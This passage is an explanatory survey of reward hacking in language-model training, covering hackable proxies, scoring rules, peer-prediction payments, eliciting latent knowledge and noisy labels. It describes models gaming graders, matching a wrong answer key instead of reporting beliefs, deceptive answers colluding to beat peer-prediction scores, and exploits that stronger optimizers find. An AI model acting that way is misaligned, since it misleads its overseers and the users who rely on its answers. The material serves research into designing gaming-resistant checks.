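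Two kinds of evidence can support the claim that a check resists gaming. A proof about incentives shows which behavior has the highest expected reward under stated assumptions. Training results show that particular training runs ended without the model finding an exploit. Rewarding correctness plus the Brier score has both kinds of support. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used to reward corrections have only training results, which cover 360 steps.

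Neither a proof nor a record of past runs guarantees the result of the next run. The log score is provably proper, but the proof doesn't cover the update rule, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation could still produce overconfident forecasts. Results from past runs may not apply to a longer run or a different model.

### How rare an unhackable proxy is

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe whatever path training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

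In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to answers, which makes a safe proxy much harder to find. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, but the training reward for a wrong answer is only −1.

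| Policy | Average training reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time, wrong 40% | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The training reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet it prefers the policy that is worse for the user.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that every probability can shift a little, independently of the others. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often each outcome occurs, so if two rewards rank any policies differently, some small shift in the probabilities will raise one average and lower the other. In the example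 above, only a penalty of 3 avoids this, apart from rescaling all the rewards together. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when each is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each state and takes each action.

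The impossibility result may not apply strictly to language models. A network with a fixed number of parameters can't assign arbitrary probabilities to every possible text, so the policies it can reach may not contain an open set. The definition is also very demanding, since it counts pairs of policies that training would almost never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their requirement too restrictive and proposes a definition based on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

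The "non-hackable" confidence rewards of Tan and colleagues meet a weaker standard, which concerns only the strategy that earns the highest reward. Under correctness plus the Brier score, a model that is right half the time and always states 100% confidence earns 0 on average. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence earns 0.16. If the developer cares only about accuracy, training could therefore raise the reward while making the model worse, even though the highest reward goes to a model that is as accurate as possible.

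### Paying for truthful reports without an answer key

Peer prediction, a method from economics, can be used for questions that have no answer key. It scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives an example with restaurant customers. Everyone knows that the restaurant satisfies a fixed share of its customers, and that every share from 40% to 80% is equally likely. A satisfied customer should give the next customer a 62.2% chance of being satisfied, and a dissatisfied one should give 56.7%. The mechanism converts each customer's report into the matching prediction and scores that prediction against another customer's report, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

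| Customer's report | Other customer reports "satisfied" | Other customer reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | 0.715 | 0.226 |
| "Dissatisfied" | 0.624 | 0.358 |

If the others are truthful, a satisfied customer expects 0.622 × 0.715 + 0.378 × 0.226, or about 0.530, from telling the truth and 0.524 from lying. A dissatisfied customer expects 0.509 from telling the truth and 0.503 from lying. Each customer therefore does best by telling the truth when the others do, though only by a small margin.

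However, if everyone always says "satisfied", everyone gets 0.715, and anyone who switches gets only 0.624. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because nobody gains by switching and the reports contain no information about the restaurant. Kong and colleagues discourage it by penalizing a respondent whenever all the others give the same report. This works only if the group is large enough that honest respondents rarely all agree.

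*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) also asks respondents to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 20%, its score is ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If 70% give an answer and the average prediction was 80%, its score is about −0.13. People who hold a minority view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so they can score well by stating it. The proof assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, and it needs a very large group.

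*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to language models that judge another model's answers. Two judges label two batches of answers as correct or incorrect. For each batch, a two-by-two table counts each pair of labels, and the reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. Suppose that in each batch of ten, both judges say "correct" five times, both say "incorrect" three times, and they disagree once in each direction. Each determinant is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14, so the reward is 14 × 14 = 196. If a judge always says "correct", each table has a row of zeros, so its reward is zero. The team proves that truthful reporting is the best strategy under its assumptions, and reports factual accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods, without changing the models' weights.

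The payment can still reward agreement on something irrelevant. If both judges call the five longest answers in each batch correct, the determinant is 25 and the payment rises to 625. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when respondents share a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as the length of an essay, a mechanism without trusted answers or advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed cannot guarantee that truthful reports earn the highest payment. Judge models share many such signals, including tone.

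Gao and colleagues recommend checking a few reports against a trusted evaluator, paying for agreement on those, and paying a constant amount for the rest. Reporting truthfully is then each respondent's best strategy, whatever the others do. This scheme also needs fewer trusted checks than combining such checks with any of the peer-prediction methods the paper examined. Random spot checks therefore look like the better use of a small budget for expert labels.

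*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction for training. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second answer's score is the increase in log probability, so an answer that doubles the probability scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This second step restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

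The results are less encouraging for factual questions. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The score is also vulnerable to collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. Training used fixed pairs, so the model could not search for answers that exploit the score.

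*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested a related score on answers altered to manipulate the grader. The score kept an AUROC above 0.70, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for judge models. Resisting these alterations is easier than resisting a model that keeps adapting to the score.

### Reporting a belief or predicting the grader

Peer prediction can't expose an error that all the respondents share. A related problem arises when a model knows something that its grader doesn't. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows the diamond in place. The AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching believe it is safe.

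Developers could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases in which people know the truth. The AI could fit those cases equally well by reporting what it believes or by predicting what a person looking at the screen would believe. These two policies give different answers only when people are mistaken, and such cases are either missing from the training data or wrongly labeled.

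Wrong labels reward a model for predicting the labels instead of honestly reporting its beliefs. Suppose an archive gives the wrong opening date for 2 of 100 lighthouses, and the model knows all the true dates. If answers are graded against the archive, the model scores 98 points by reporting the true dates and 100 by giving the archive's dates.

Reporting a belief may be easier for a model to learn than predicting what a person would think, because the model already has the belief. But language models learn to predict what people write, so predicting what a person would think may also be easy to learn. What probes detect is similarly unclear. Prasad and colleagues fitted theirs to a fact-checker's verdicts, so a probe may detect that a fact-checker would reject a claim, which usually but not always means that the claim is false.

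A developer can test for the difference by giving the model evidence that the grader lacks. For example, the model could read a letter showing that the archive has the wrong date, while the grader sees only the archive. If the model still reports the true date after training, that is evidence of honest reporting, at least in cases of this kind. The confession experiments came closest to solving the problem in practice, but they relied on faults that the judge could verify once the model had pointed them out.

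### What wrong labels do

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching its confidence to the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened in 1911, but the answer key lists 1907. Under a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, answering "1907" with 100% confidence earns 1, while answering "1911" with 95% confidence earns −0.90. An audit that used the same key would also mark "1907" as correct.

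Training for accuracy can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors have no common pattern. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*) compared the updates that different labels would produce from the same answers to mathematics problems. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels left the average direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Random errors mostly cancel out over a large batch, while errors with a common pattern add up. If a share ε of the labels is randomly reversed, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% it keeps 40% of its size.

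On all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined, the average update with majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as with true labels, within the margin of error. This helps explain why majority-vote rewards can work for a while even though the model influences the labels. In the end, though, training with true labels led to better majority answers on new problems.

Tolerance for errors also varies by model and subject. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama's results on new mathematics problems got worse once at least half of the training labels were wrong, and so did Qwen's results on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that real errors are often not purely random. For example, a widespread misconception would put the same mistake in many labels.

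Stated confidence is more fragile, because even random errors distort it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a faulty grader by two rates, which can be written as a, the share of wrong answers it marks right, and b, the share of right answers it marks wrong. An answer with probability p of being right then has probability

a + (1 − a − b)p

of being marked right, and a proper scoring rule teaches the model to state this number. If both error rates are 10%, the model learns to state 82% when its true chance is 90%, and 18% when its true chance is 10%. Better answers still have a higher expected reward as long as a + b is less than 1, so accuracy can improve while confidence gets worse.

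A developer who has measured both rates can reverse the formula, for example (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90. The correction works only if the rates are the same for all kinds of answers. A grader that is harsher on obscure topics would still leave the model miscalibrated on them.

### Exploits that training doesn't find

A hackable reward can work if training never reaches the exploit. Tan and colleagues, for example, tested a doubled Brier penalty that barely affected accuracy on BigMath but ruined it on DeepMath. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training exploited deliberately flawed rewards in five of nine settings.

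Whether a model learns an exploit depends largely on how often it produces the exploit by chance. If one answer in 10,000 contains the exploit, a run that samples 8,000 answers has about a 55% chance of producing it at least once. A run that samples 800,000 should produce it about 80 times, and the update can reinforce it each time.

This objection is sound, but it justifies using a hackable reward only within limits the developer has tested, such as a strong KL penalty, a fixed set of preference pairs or early stopping. A developer who relaxes any of these limits has to repeat the audit, even if the reward is unchanged.

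### When a more capable model outgrows the check

A more capable model or a better training algorithm can find exploits that earlier ones missed. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel under improved training. The robot exceeded previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

Judge models can also fail when they rate stronger models. Qiu and colleagues found that judges identified honest answers less reliably than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, even beyond a factor of 100. The researchers explain that a weak expert (the model making the predictions) can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answers it reads, and a deceptive answer hurts its predictions more. Most of the deceptive models were following an instruction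 to deceive, and none had been trained against the peer-prediction score, so a capable model might still learn to exploit it.

Checks on short answers and stated confidence for set questions should be less threatened by greater capability. The highest-scoring strategy is already the one the developer wants, and a better optimizer should come closer to it. The main remaining danger is that a capable model learns to predict errors in the answer key. Checks on relevance and sincerity lack this protection because they work only while fooling the grader is harder than being relevant or sincere, so developers need to retest them with each new model.
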